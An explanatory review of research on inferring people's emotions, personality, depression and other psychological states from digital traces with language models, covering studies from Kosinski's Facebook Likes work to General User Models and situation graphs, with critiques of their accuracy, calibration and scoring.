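# Inferring people's emotions and psychological states from their digital traces with language models

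## Digital traces, psychological states and what language models changed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate a person's emotions, personality and wellbeing from the messages, posts and other records they leave behind. Psychologists and computer scientists were already doing this with simpler statistical methods in the early 2010s. These estimates are of practical interest because a system can use them to adapt its behaviour to its user.

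Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give an illustrative example that does not come from a participant. A woman asks a chatbot to help edit a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send the client handoff tonight. Although she never says she feels pressured, the system outputs "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78%.

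Her messages are digital traces, which are any records a person leaves by using digital systems, such as messages, posts, log entries, photos or chatbot conversations. The fever and the promised handoff can become stored facts, which are things she said that a system keeps for later use. The work pressure is an inferred state, a system's conclusion about someone's emotion, mood, goal or mental health that the person did not state. Monteiro and colleagues describe two hops from digital traces to inferred states. The first extracts explicit facts from the messages, and these correspond to what chatbot companies call memories. The second draws conclusions from those facts and needs knowledge from outside the conversation. Her request for sick leave doesn't include her feelings about work, so the model relies on a general expectation about people who offer to finish a job while running a temperature.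 Such a conclusion can be reasonable and still wrong about her, since she may have made the offer because she likes the client.

A state is temporary, such as feeling pressed tonight, whereas a trait is a lasting disposition, such as extraversion. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* explains that many personality psychologists treat a trait as the pattern that a person's states form across situations. On this view, an extravert is outgoing more often than other people, but not all the time. One state is therefore weak evidence of a trait. For extraversion, a single report of a state typically correlates with the trait at only about .21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A system needs much more evidence to infer that someone is an anxious person than to infer from one late handoff that they feel pressed tonight. According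 to *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*, researchers usually assess traits once, by asking people how they typically think, feel and behave, and assess states repeatedly, by asking about the present moment.

Emotion researchers often place a passing feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and activation, also called arousal, is how calm or excited it is. Work pressure and the listlessness of a fever are both unpleasant, but work pressure is high in activation and listlessness is low. *Conscious experience and emotion* presents valence and activation as the dimensions of "core affect", a background feeling that a person always has. Some psychologists doubt that arousal is as fundamental as valence.

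A first-party label is a description of a psychological state given by the person who has it, and a third-party label is one given by an observer, human or machine. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that research on emotion in text has relied heavily on third-party labels, for which hired annotators read a stranger's words and choose an emotion. A model could therefore agree with every annotator and still be wrong about what the writer felt.

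A system needs a format for storing its conclusions about a person. A schema is the fixed set of categories and relations the system may use to describe that person, and computer scientists call a formal schema an ontology. *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling* (Shin, Alirezaie and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology with 11 kinds of item and 14 kinds of link to turn one moment of a life into a situation graph, a set of three-part statements such as "person, feels, stressed". A user model is everything a system holds about one person in order to adapt to them, including both stored facts and inferences. Adaptation, or personalisation, is any change in what the system says or does because of that model. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a user model built from screenshots. After a friend's wedding invitation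 appeared on the first author's screen, an assistant using the model found a place to rent a suit within his budget without being asked.

### Traits from Likes, depression from posts

Psychologists have shown that people can roughly guess a stranger's personality from a look at their office or bedroom. The 2018 review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* uses the phrase "behavioural residue" for the online equivalent, such as browsing histories and habits of language.

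Most of this research tries to infer the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People score higher or lower on each trait rather than being sorted into types. The scores usually come from a questionnaire people fill in about themselves.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) made the subject famous, using Facebook Likes rather than language. Its data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken personality tests through a Facebook application called myPersonality and had shared their Likes, the pages and posts they had marked with approval. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions, and used ordinary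 regressions to predict the volunteers' test scores and profile details from those dimensions. Predicted openness correlated with the questionnaire score at .43, and extraversion at .40. The openness figure is close to the correlation of about .50 between the scores of people who take the openness questionnaire twice. Even so, most of the variation between people remains unexplained. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains, squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of .40 means 16%.

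The result that the model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases also needs careful interpretation. The figure is an "area under the curve", or AUC, which means that given one man from each group, the model ranks the pair correctly 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay, and identifying them among all the men is much harder than ranking a pair. Still, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked any explicitly gay group. The predictions relied mostly on likes for popular and seemingly uninformative items such as Britney Spears, so staying silent about their orientation would not have protected users from being identified this way.

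Satisfaction with life was the least accurately predicted of the psychological measures, at .17. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that the questionnaire score changes with a person's mood, whereas Likes build up over a long period. If they were right, such traces are better suited to inferring traits than states. Other studies of the period reached similar accuracy for personality. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found average correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion across several types of digital trace.

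Depression lasts longer than a passing mood but is less permanent than a trait, and researchers have looked for signs of it in people's posts. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) paid crowdworkers to complete a standard depression questionnaire and collected a year of Twitter posts from 476 of them, 171 of whom scored above the threshold for depression. For those 171, the team used posts from the year before each person's reported onset. The team computed 188 features for each person, covering posting times, contacts, pronouns and emotional vocabulary, and used fixed word lists to score valence and activation. The best classifier was right about 70% of the time, a modest gain over the 64% from always answering "not depressed", and it missed more than a third of the depressed users.

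Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, identified depression from medical records instead of a questionnaire. They obtained the Facebook histories of 683 consenting emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression, and used only what each patient had written before the diagnosis first appeared. Their model predicted depression with an AUC of .69, or .72 using only the last six months of those posts. This is roughly how well ordinary screening questionnaires agree with medical records.

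In both depression studies, people with depression used "I" and "me" more, but their posting habits differed. The depressed Twitter users posted 38% less than the others and were most active late at night. The Facebook patients who were later diagnosed with depression wrote more words a year than the comparison group and posted at nearly the same hours. A classifier that had learned from the Twitter data to treat infrequent posting as a sign of depression could well have misclassified the Facebook patients.

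### Asking a language model instead

In 2023 researchers began using language models without training them for the task. Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, found that GPT-3, given no examples, came somewhat close to an existing pre-trained system. Peters and Matz (2023) ran a fuller test in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. They took 1,000 adults from the same myPersonality data that Kosinski had used, with each person's latest 200 Facebook updates, which averaged about 17 words. They gave the updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, with a short instruction to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits and return only the numbers. They averaged the ratings across batches and three repetitions, and compared the result with each person's answers to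 a 100-item questionnaire.

The average correlation was .29 (.27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4). Peters and Matz compare this with an average of .37 from an earlier model trained specifically on Facebook text. The models reached much of their accuracy after the first 20 updates. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also provided ratings, which correlated with the users' own answers at .30. So the models did about as well as friends filling in a ten-item form, though 68 people is a small sample.

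A correlation of .29, when squared, accounts for about 8% of the variation. That is far too little for judging one applicant or patient, but it may be enough for an advertiser addressing a million people, who only needs to be right slightly more often than chance. Both models also tended to rate people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves, and on several traits the errors were larger for men. Correlations don't show this kind of error because they compare people's relative positions and are unaffected by a shift that applies to everyone.

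Peters and Matz established that the method can work without training. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, and later studies have tried newer models on more private text, including chat histories and direct messages.

### What changed

So accuracy did not leap. What fell was the amount of preparation.

Every earlier model needed a labelled training set, meaning traces from many people together with each person's questionnaire score or diagnosis. These sets were slow to assemble and depended on people's willingness to share their data. Of the 1,583 crowdworkers who completed De Choudhury's survey, only 637 agreed to share their Twitter feeds. Peters and Matz identify this requirement as what had held back the wide use of automated profiling, and a few lines of instruction can now replace it. Labels are still needed, however, to measure how often a model is wrong. Earlier researchers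 had to collect people's own answers or medical records to build a model, so they always had something to check it against. Someone who asks a chatbot can skip that step. Even researchers who want to check a model may lack the data to do so. Because real people do not annotate their lives with knowledge graphs, Shin and colleagues tested their method on 75 invented situations in the life of one fictional marketing analyst.

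A second change is the range of data these systems can use. The regressions of 2013 could use only Likes. The system of Shaikh and colleagues accepts whatever the underlying model can process, including screenshots, notifications and files, and Monteiro and colleagues adapted the same design to exported ChatGPT histories. The range of possible output has also grown. Kosinski's method could score only attributes that he and his colleagues had measured in their volunteers, whereas Shaikh's system writes free sentences about its user, including about things no questionnaire has a scale for. One such sentence stated, at a confidence of 0.5, that the author was struggling with the technical evaluation in his paper.

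A language model can also connect separate remarks that a person made months or years apart. Earlier regressions used Likes accumulated over long periods but only added up their weights. Peters and Matz likewise averaged separate ratings, and Marengo and Settanni (2025), who used two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, stress that such aggregation makes the inferences more reliable. Shaikh's system instead retrieves earlier statements that bear on a new observation and revises them, so a fever in March and a deadline in June can end up in one conclusion. The person may have mentioned them in different settings and meant to keep them apart. Privacy theorists discuss this concern in terms of contextual integrity, the idea that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting where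 someone shared it.

Finally, the cost per person is small. Peters and Matz call the method cheap without giving a price, but 200 updates of 17 words come to about 3,400 words, the length of a long magazine article, which supports their claim. Du, Li and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Data Privacy*) note that powerful models have become much easier and more affordable to use, and they list inferring personal attributes from public posts among the likely abuses. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could use software to infer what a person had not meant to share. At that time, a friend would have needed a model trained on data from thousands of volunteers.

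### From the note to its effects

The sick-leave note goes through several stages before it can affect the woman who wrote it, and errors can arise independently at each. Collection comes first, when a system receives the note, a whole chat history or a stream of screenshots. Inference then produces the claim about work pressure, and description fits that claim into the categories of a schema. Monteiro and colleagues' tool has six categories (identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals). None is specifically for passing feelings, which makes it easy to file one bad evening as something more permanent.

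Storage determines how long the claim lasts and what information stays attached to it. Shaikh's system gives each statement a decay factor, so a statement that someone is a doctoral student persists, while one about debugging a memory leak fades. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes a "Chronicle", which stacks situation graphs in chronological order and links their contents to the source documents. If a system doesn't keep the 78% with the claim, its guess can't be told apart from something she said. Adaptation is the stage she might notice, since it could appear as a gentler tone, an offer to draft the handoff, or an advertisement.

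Control is a person's ability to withhold messages, forbid certain inferences, correct or delete an entry, or limit who may use it. One of Monteiro's participants found that the system had inferred a habit from a single request, and she wanted only to be able to reply that it was wrong.

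## How a system turns traces into a description of a person

Once a system has collected the sick-leave note, it has to turn the note into statements about the woman who wrote it. Researchers have built two different designs for doing this. In the General User Model (GUM) of Shaikh and colleagues, a language model writes free-form sentences about a person and attaches a confidence value to each. In Situation Graph Prediction, a task that Shin and colleagues proposed in February 2026, the model fills in a fixed schema. Both designs have to infer something a person did not write from what she did write, and the two steps of that inference fail in different ways.

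### From message to fact, and from fact to inference

Monteiro and colleagues illustrate the second hop with the fact "Works as a software engineer at Google", from which a model may conclude that the person "Likely earns $180–250K". No message mentioned a salary. The figure comes from what the model learned in training about pay at large technology companies. The mutual information between the input and the inferred attribute is low, meaning that the message alone provides little information about the salary.

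This kind of inference therefore largely describes people who resemble the user. It tends to be right about typical people and wrong about unusual ones, such as an engineer who works two days a week. Rereading her messages would not expose the mistake, because nothing in them contradicts the inference.

Extracting facts from messages looks safer than drawing inferences, and Monteiro and colleagues gave this step to a smaller and cheaper model (GPT-4.1 Mini) in their research tool, the Reflective Layer, while a stronger one (GPT-5.1) drew the inferences. But extraction can still fail. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the system took a detail of the advertised role to be true of the participant. Similarly, when someone tried Shaikh and colleagues' system on an email inbox, it attributed the interest described in a phishing message to the recipient,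 with fairly high confidence. In both cases the system read the text correctly but was wrong about whom it described. Inboxes and chat histories are full of other people's words, so this error is likely to be common.

GUM separates fact from inference slightly differently. Shaikh and colleagues call the raw input "observations" and everything the model writes about the user "propositions". Propositions include both observed facts and inferences, distinguished only by a confidence score. "User is invited to friend's wedding" has a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation appeared on the screen, while "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" has a confidence of 0.4. Monteiro and colleagues added a separate extraction step to the same design so that a user could trace each inference back through the facts to particular messages.

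### How a General User Model works

The process begins with small programs called observers. The screen observer takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) then transcribes what has changed and describes what the user has been doing over as many as ten recent frames. Shaikh and colleagues treat the result as a factual record, but it includes some guesswork. For example, their sample transcript describes a warning in a document editor as "possibly due to a formatting issue". The system's output also occasionally included applications that were not on the user's computer.

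The next step is an audit meant to keep private material out of the model. Suppose a professor types a banking password. The system retrieves the information it already holds about him, which shows that he is careful with credentials and discusses money only with his wife. It then answers questions based on contextual integrity: what type of data this is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go through. In this case the answer to the last question is no, and the system blocks the observation. A drawback of this design is that the system must already hold a good deal of information about a person to work out what that person would want kept private.

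Whatever passes the audit goes to a language model, Llama 3.3 in the published version, which writes its reasoning before its conclusion. From screenshots of the first author switching between a half-written paper and YouTube, it wrote that he appeared distracted, and then proposed that he "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". The same model then rates its support for the statement from 1 to 10, generating the number as text rather than calculating it, and the system rescales the rating to a confidence value between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues ask for a written rating because the probabilities that the model assigns internally to its own words tend to be overconfident. They also instruct the model to be conservative, because the user may have looked at an application on the screen for only a second.

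Before storing a new statement, the system searches for old ones that bear on it. An ordinary keyword-matching method gives each stored statement a relevance score, which the system then reduces with age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

The language model also rates each statement's decay. If the system divides this rating by ten, as it does with confidence, a statement with the lowest decay rating keeps 82% of its relevance after one day and 14% after ten days, while one with the highest rating keeps 14% after one day. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the scale. In an earlier passage, the statement that the author is a doctoral student has a decay factor of 1.0 and the one about a memory leak has 0.6. With those values, the formula would make the statement about the doctorate lose relevance faster than the one about the memory leak. The system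 also marks down statements that repeat ones it has already selected, so that the search returns a varied set.

The language model then sorts the retrieved statements into identical, similar and unrelated, and rewrites those that the new evidence affects. In the worked example, the stored statement about viewing recipes has a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new statement, also at 6, records that the author messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 and the lowest decay rating. The author confirmed his weakness for ice cream, but the model still inferred a habit with full confidence from two incidents recorded at moderate confidence. It could similarly describe someone as an anxious person on the basis of two tense evenings.

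Revision can also lower confidence in a statement when new evidence contradicts old evidence. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store so the user can still see it, but searches leave it out by default.

### What other software does with the statements

Any application with the user's permission can query the collection. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a notification filter. Without the user's GUM, a language model let through every message they tried, including one about an ice cream recipe and one headed "Job Opportunity at Startup". With the GUM, it let through only a conference registration deadline. The statements given to the model included an inference that the author "is quite happy as a Ph.D. student". If that inference was wrong, he could have missed a job he wanted, and no notification would have alerted him to the error.

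Their assistant, Gumbo, goes further and makes suggestions unprompted. For each one, the language model estimates the probability P that the user will find it valuable, the benefit B if so, the cost F of an unwanted interruption and the cost M of staying silent when help was needed. Gumbo speaks up when the expected value of interrupting exceeds that of keeping quiet:

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

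This rearranges to P > F / (B + F + M). With a benefit of 8 and both costs at 4, the assistant needs just over a 25% chance of being useful. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, set out the rule in 1999, and the difficulty since then has been estimating its values. Here the language model estimates all four from statements it has inferred about the user, so a mistaken one can distort both sides of the inequality. Too many suggestions still got through, so the team capped them at one a minute.

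### How often the statements are true

In an initial test, 18 people, mostly from the researchers' own university, each had a GUM process the latest 200 emails in their main inbox. Each person then judged 30 statements about themselves as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They accepted 76% of the full system's statements, 73% of those from the version that could not search its older statements, and 74% of those from the version that could neither search nor revise them. These differences are too small to show that searching or revising made individual statements more accurate. But people preferred the full system's statements when they compared them side by side.

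The machinery changed the confidence values. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 for a true statement and 0.64 for a false one, so lower scores are better. The score was 0.36 without search and 0.17 with it. Every statement at the highest confidence was right.

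They call this well calibrated, but giving every statement the same confidence of 76%, the overall hit rate, would have scored about .18. The separate confidence values therefore added almost nothing. When five people later ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, they accepted 79% of the statements, but the Brier score was .28, worse than the .25 that comes from answering 50% every time. On that evidence, a user or an application should not read a GUM's 0.5 as an even chance.

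The confidence scores at least erred on the side of caution, since statements were true more often than the scores suggested. This is probably because the prompt calls for a rating of how much evidence supports a statement, and a 3 out of 10 for evidence doesn't mean a 30% chance of being true. "Likes her job" can have little evidence behind it and still be likely, because many people like their jobs.

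The hit rate is also hard to interpret, because many of the statements that people accepted in the email test would be accepted by plenty of strangers too, such as that someone values their privacy or knows that investing carries risks. Others are plain facts about employment or research topics. Neither test has a separate hit rate for statements about feelings, which is the figure that matters most for inferred states. The screen study did produce some of these statements, and participants marked them as correct: one person "may be experiencing stress or pressure" because of unread emails, and another "is unhappy with their job". The participant with the unread emails said she felt validated, but it is hard to know whether she would have described her week as stressful without the suggestion. People also found it harder to work out why the system had made such judgements than to see where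 it had got a fact.

Recruitment for the screen study depended on trust. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said he would never have installed the program otherwise. The inbox also gave a limited view of a person. Some GUMs focused on a person's finances or a recent purchase because that was what the emails were about.

### A form with fixed boxes

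Free sentences are hard to compare or search systematically because their wording is unrestricted. For example, "feels under pressure", "is struggling with the deadline" and "seems tense" may or may not mean the same thing. A schema avoids this problem by allowing only certain entries.

Shin and colleagues build their ontology on DOLCE Ultralite, a general-purpose ontology that supplies basic notions such as situation, participant and event. The items in a situation graph are called nodes, and each link between two nodes forms a triple of subject, relation and object. Each of the 11 kinds of node has a fixed list of permitted names. Each of the 14 types of link allows only certain kinds of node at each end, so the graph can link feeling stressed to a person but not to a location. The kinds of node and types of link fall into four groups, which cover participants, place and time, the atmosphere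 of the setting, and psychological states.

The schema also divides its elements into surface and latent. Surface elements are the parts of a situation that could plausibly appear in a person's traces, such as who was there, the type of place and the time. Latent elements concern internal states, namely emotions and their valence, which the schema attaches through relations such as "feels", "evokes" and "has valence".

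In the sick-leave note example, a system might have three artifacts, the researchers' term for individual traces: the woman's request to the chatbot, sent at 7.42 in the morning, a calendar entry for the client handoff that day, and a text to a friend that reads "fever again, of course it's today". A plausible graph would contain the triples below. "Feels" and "has valence" are relations from the schema, and the other relation names are simplified.

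| Triple | Basis in the artifacts | Element |
|---|---|---|
| situation, has participant, woman | She wrote all three | Surface |
| situation, has participant, manager | The note is addressed to the manager | Surface |
| situation, has time, morning | Time of the chatbot request | Surface |
| situation, has place, home | Nobody mentions it, but she has just woken up ill | Surface |
| situation, has social context, professional | The manager and the client handoff | Surface |
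| woman, feels, stressed | The offer to work while ill, and the text to the friend | Latent |
| stressed, has valence, negative | Follows from the emotion | Latent |

Whether an element is surface or latent depends on the type of thing it describes, while the two hops depend on whether the person said it, so the two distinctions don't quite match. For example, her being at home is a surface element even though the system has to infer it, and someone who writes "I'm so stressed" has stated a latent element directly.

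The table also loses nuance and uncertainty that GUM would keep. "Of course it's today" could express stress, or it could be a joke by someone who finds her luck funny. A free-text system could write that she is wryly resigned and give this a confidence of 0.4. The graph is limited to a fixed list of emotions, and a triple has no field for confidence. Choosing the emotions on that list is a value judgement, and Shin and colleagues themselves describe such ontologies as normative.

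### From one moment to a Chronicle

Situation graphs are the building blocks of a larger project, Perspective-Aware AI, which researchers at Flybits Labs, Toronto Metropolitan University and MIT have developed over several years. The project aims to let people see the world from perspectives other than their own. The MIT Media Lab describes a network whose members view information from one another's perspective and share their expertise, and it lists peer-to-peer learning and "Digital Immortality" among the possible uses. The system therefore needs a lasting model of each person, called a Chronicle.

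The Chronicle is written as ⟨G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ⟩, with one situation graph for each moment. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* adds a step that merges the sequence into one large graph. A manager who appears in forty situations becomes a single node, and repeated triples are combined into one that keeps all their dates. Habits and trends that software detects across the merged graph also become part of the Chronicle.

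This last step turns states into something like traits. If eight of ten Monday mornings contain "feels stressed", the Chronicle can record a pattern. Such a pattern is more reliable than a single reading only if the errors in each moment are independent and partly cancel out, which they may not. A model that mistakes one woman's clipped writing style for stress will make the same mistake every Monday, and the merged graph will then contain repeated evidence of a stress pattern she does not have.

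*Perspective-Aware AI in Extended Reality* (Platnick, Gruener and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model might drive a virtual environment. In one of its two scenarios, a user sits at a virtual desk. Off-the-shelf detectors register lowered brows and a downward gaze and output the triple "user, has emotion, sad". A language model turns this into a description of the situation and adds another triple, "has possible cause, missing someone". The system then searches the user's Chronicle for a memory, finds a trip with a best friend, and hangs a photograph of it in a frame of the user's favourite colour. The aim is to make the user happier, "or influence another emotion", depending on the application.

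The system infers an emotion from the user's face, then a cause for the emotion, and finally chooses an intervention, with the face as its only evidence. Only the word "possible" in the relation's name marks the uncertainty, and the system doesn't account for it in the next step. The user's reaction then feeds back into the Chronicle. In the other scenario, which uses a display of credit card spending, the system records a long look at a pie chart as "user, has emotion, curious". Platnick and colleagues present these scenarios as a proof of concept, which shows that the parts connect but not whether the user was sad or missing anyone.

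### Inferring the graph, and inventing the life

Shin and colleagues state the task as a formula. Let X stand for the artifacts from some stretch of time and G for a situation graph that the schema allows. The system should return

Ĝ = argmax P(G | X)

which means the graph that is most probable given the artifacts. By Bayes' rule, P(G | X) is proportional to P(X | G) × P(G). A good graph therefore has to satisfy two demands: someone in that situation would be likely to leave these traces, and the situation itself must not be too rare. An offer to work through a fever is what one would expect from a stressed employee, and also from a contented one who likes the client, so the answer depends partly on how common each sort of employee is.

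Nobody calculates these probabilities in practice. A language model reads the artifacts and the schema's definitions and writes a list of triples, and the formula describes what that list is supposed to be. The output doesn't show uncertainty because the argmax keeps only the most probable graph. If "stressed" has a probability of 40% and "excited" has 38%, the output is the same as if "stressed" had 95%.

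To train or test such a system, researchers need artifacts paired with the correct graph. Such pairs are not available from real life, so Shin and colleagues generate them, starting with the graph. They first sample a valid graph from the schema, for example a job interview with certain participants, a place and an emotion. They then prompt a language model to write the emails, chat logs and calendar entries that such a situation might leave behind, instructing it to keep everything consistent with the graph. The graph then serves as the answer key. The method uses no private data, and no annotator has to guess what a stranger felt, because the emotion is specified before the artifacts are written.

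*PrivacyBench* (2025) also generates profiles first, for a community of invented people, and only then writes their text messages, emails and, as the most sensitive layer, their chats with an AI assistant. It tests how a personalised system handles information of differing sensitivity. Planted secrets suit this test because a system can leak them as easily as real ones, but planted information is harder to use for studying emotions.

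### The pilot

The pilot's 75 situations come with 225 artifacts, mostly text with some images and audio. The situations cover the work, health, personal life and friendships of Elise Navarro, a fictional 28-year-old Filipino analyst in Toronto, from 2021 to 2025. A human expert reviewed the material, and the researchers arranged it into a coherent timeline.

Before inference, software turns every artifact into text. Images become tags and short summaries, and recordings become transcripts with notes such as "voice tremor". The language model then receives this text with the full definitions of the schema. In one of the two conditions, it also receives the three solved examples whose artifacts most resemble those of the situation being tested. The team tested each situation once, drawing the examples from 60 other situations.

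The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predicted triples that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct triples that the model found. F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the model returned eight triples for the sick-leave note and four of them matched the seven in the table, precision would be .50, recall .57 and F1 .53. Strict F1 counts only identical wording as a match. Soft F1 converts each triple into a numerical representation of its meaning and counts pairs with a similarity of at least .8 as matches, so "anxious" might match "stressed".

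The first version of the study used only OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the definitions alone, its soft F1 was .145, and with three examples it rose to .424. Under the second condition it scored .464 on surface elements and .351 on latent ones. A revised version added two more models, which did better:

| Model | Soft F1, no examples | Soft F1, three examples | Strict F1, three examples | Reported gap between surface and latent, three examples |
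|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .145 | .424 | .163 | .53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .174 | .486 | .221 | .67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .291 | .623 | .323 | .70 |

Newer models have since surpassed all three and would probably score higher. The revised paper went to a workshop held in August 2026. The workshop's accepted papers are non-archival, according to PILA 2026's *Personal Intelligence in the Agentic AI Era*, so the researchers can still publish the work formally elsewhere.

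The models scored low without examples because their graphs disagreed with the answer key, not because the graphs were badly formed. Gemini and Claude used no invalid relations in that condition, and GPT-4o used them only about 6% of the time. Three examples removed much of the disagreement, which suggests that part of the difficulty was learning how this dataset describes things. Examples can also help because they all concern the same woman, with the same job in the same city, so a model can sometimes reuse a triple from one situation in another without inferring anything.

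### Checking the gap between surface and latent

Shin and colleagues mainly find that models recover latent states less well than surface details. For GPT-4o, the raw difference is about .11 (.464 − .351). The reported gap is .53, nearly five times as large, entirely because of a correction.

It makes sense to correct the scores because the latent elements take only 7 different values in the whole dataset, while the surface elements take 101. A lucky guess is much more likely among 7 options, so the latent score overstates the model's ability. To adjust for this, the researchers multiply each score by the Shannon entropy of its category, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the values are, and divide by a baseline entropy.

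The two versions of the paper use different baselines. The formula printed in the first version divides by the surface entropy, which would leave the surface score at .464 and shrink only the latent score, giving a gap of about .33 instead of the published .53. The revised version uses the geometric mean of the category entropies, which reproduces the published gap. The results imply that the correction multiplies the surface score by about 1.6, raising it to .75, and the latent score by about .62, lowering it to .22.

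The arithmetic now holds, but the corrected gap is still a poor guide to difficulty. A model that recovered every surface and latent element perfectly would have corrected scores of 1.6 and .62, a gap of nearly 1, even though both kinds were equally easy for it. To show no gap, a model would need an uncorrected latent score more than two and a half times its uncorrected surface score. The positive gap in every row of the results therefore comes partly from the formula.

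The correction also affects the claim that examples help with surface details more than with latent states. That claim rests on the gap growing when the models receive examples, but the formula multiplies the scores, so the gap would grow whenever both scores rose together. Without examples, scores of .145 on both kinds of element would have given GPT-4o a gap of .14, which is what the researchers report. With examples, scores of .424 on both would have given a gap of .42, so only about .11 of the reported .53 reflects a difference in how well GPT-4o did on the two kinds of element.

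This doesn't show that feelings are as easy to recover as places and times. The raw scores are higher for surface elements, and the smaller vocabulary inflates the latent score. A fairer test would compare each score with the score from always guessing the most common emotion and valence. The sample is also very small, with 15 situations in each round of testing, and the gap for GPT-4o varied between rounds with a standard deviation of .36.

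### A feeling that nobody had

Shin and colleagues distinguish a person's true state, Z, from the situation graph, G, which is a symbolic approximation of it. To make the problem tractable, they assume that the graph, rather than the true state, generates the artifacts. This assumption is true in the synthetic dataset, where a language model read "feels stressed" in the description of a fictional person, Elise Navarro, and wrote messages to match. When another model reads those messages and outputs "stressed", it has recovered the label used to write them, not a real person's state.

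The test therefore measures whether one language model can recognize the psychological state that another has written into a text. The writing model will tend to use the signs of stress that are most common in its training data, such as curt replies and late-night emails, and the reading model has learned from similar text. But real people hide their feelings from a manager, joke about them to a friend, or write an ordinary message on a terrible day, so a model that did well on Elise's emails could do much worse on theirs.

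The bias could also make the score too low. If the writing model left an emotion out of the artifacts, no reader could recover it. Checking whether each planted emotion appears in the artifacts would distinguish these omissions from the reader's mistakes, but it would again require an annotator to judge a feeling from the outside.

The data contain only one persona, Elise, so a system never has to learn to tell two people apart. Perspective-Aware AI needs that ability because two people can send the same curt email, one out of fury and the other because they are busy. Shin and colleagues say that the same method can produce more personas. These would add variety, but the differences between them would again be limited to those a language model generated.

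The pilot also doesn't test change over time. Shin and colleagues define a version of the task in which the system infers the next graph from earlier ones, using either the correct history or its own previous guesses, but they postpone it until inference from single moments is reliable. When the system relies on its own guesses, errors in a real Chronicle would build up. The researchers motivate their work with the example of an assistant that detects from a trembling voice, sparse replies and avoidance that its user is heading for a crisis. Detecting such a crisis would require inference over weeks, about a real person, from signs that the person may be trying to suppress. The researchers also ask that people keep control over what such systems infer.

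In the email test by Shaikh and colleagues, the people described in the sentences read them and said whether they were true. The test had weaknesses, but it included this source of evidence, which a synthetic dataset lacks.

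## Emotions people report and emotions a model reads in their words

Most emotion recognition datasets have only third-party labels, assigned by people other than the writers, so they cannot be used to test whether a model can tell what the writers felt. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit posts from 2020, has third-party labels for 27 emotions plus "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) still uses it to evaluate recent models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

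When a model is scored against such labels, a correct reading can even count as a mistake. If an author was joking but every annotator took the post seriously, a model that detected the joke would be marked wrong.

Researchers rely on strangers to label emotions partly because it is cheaper. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) paid £4.20 to each person who described an event from their own life and labelled their emotions, and £1.68 to each stranger who labelled the description.

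### Authors and strangers label the same posts

Li and colleagues recruited 123 American social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the previous 12 months and ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed each post expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same screenshots of the posts and similar instructions.

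| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |
| Strangers similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| Strangers unlike the author | .36 | .24 | .28 |

These are macro averages. The researchers scored each emotion separately and then averaged the scores, so grief counts as much as joy. The models did better only on recall, finding about half of the emotions that authors had ticked, while similar strangers found under a third. The models' precision was no better than the strangers'. Most of the emotions the models named were ones the author had not ticked, so a system that acted on every label would be wrong more than half the time.

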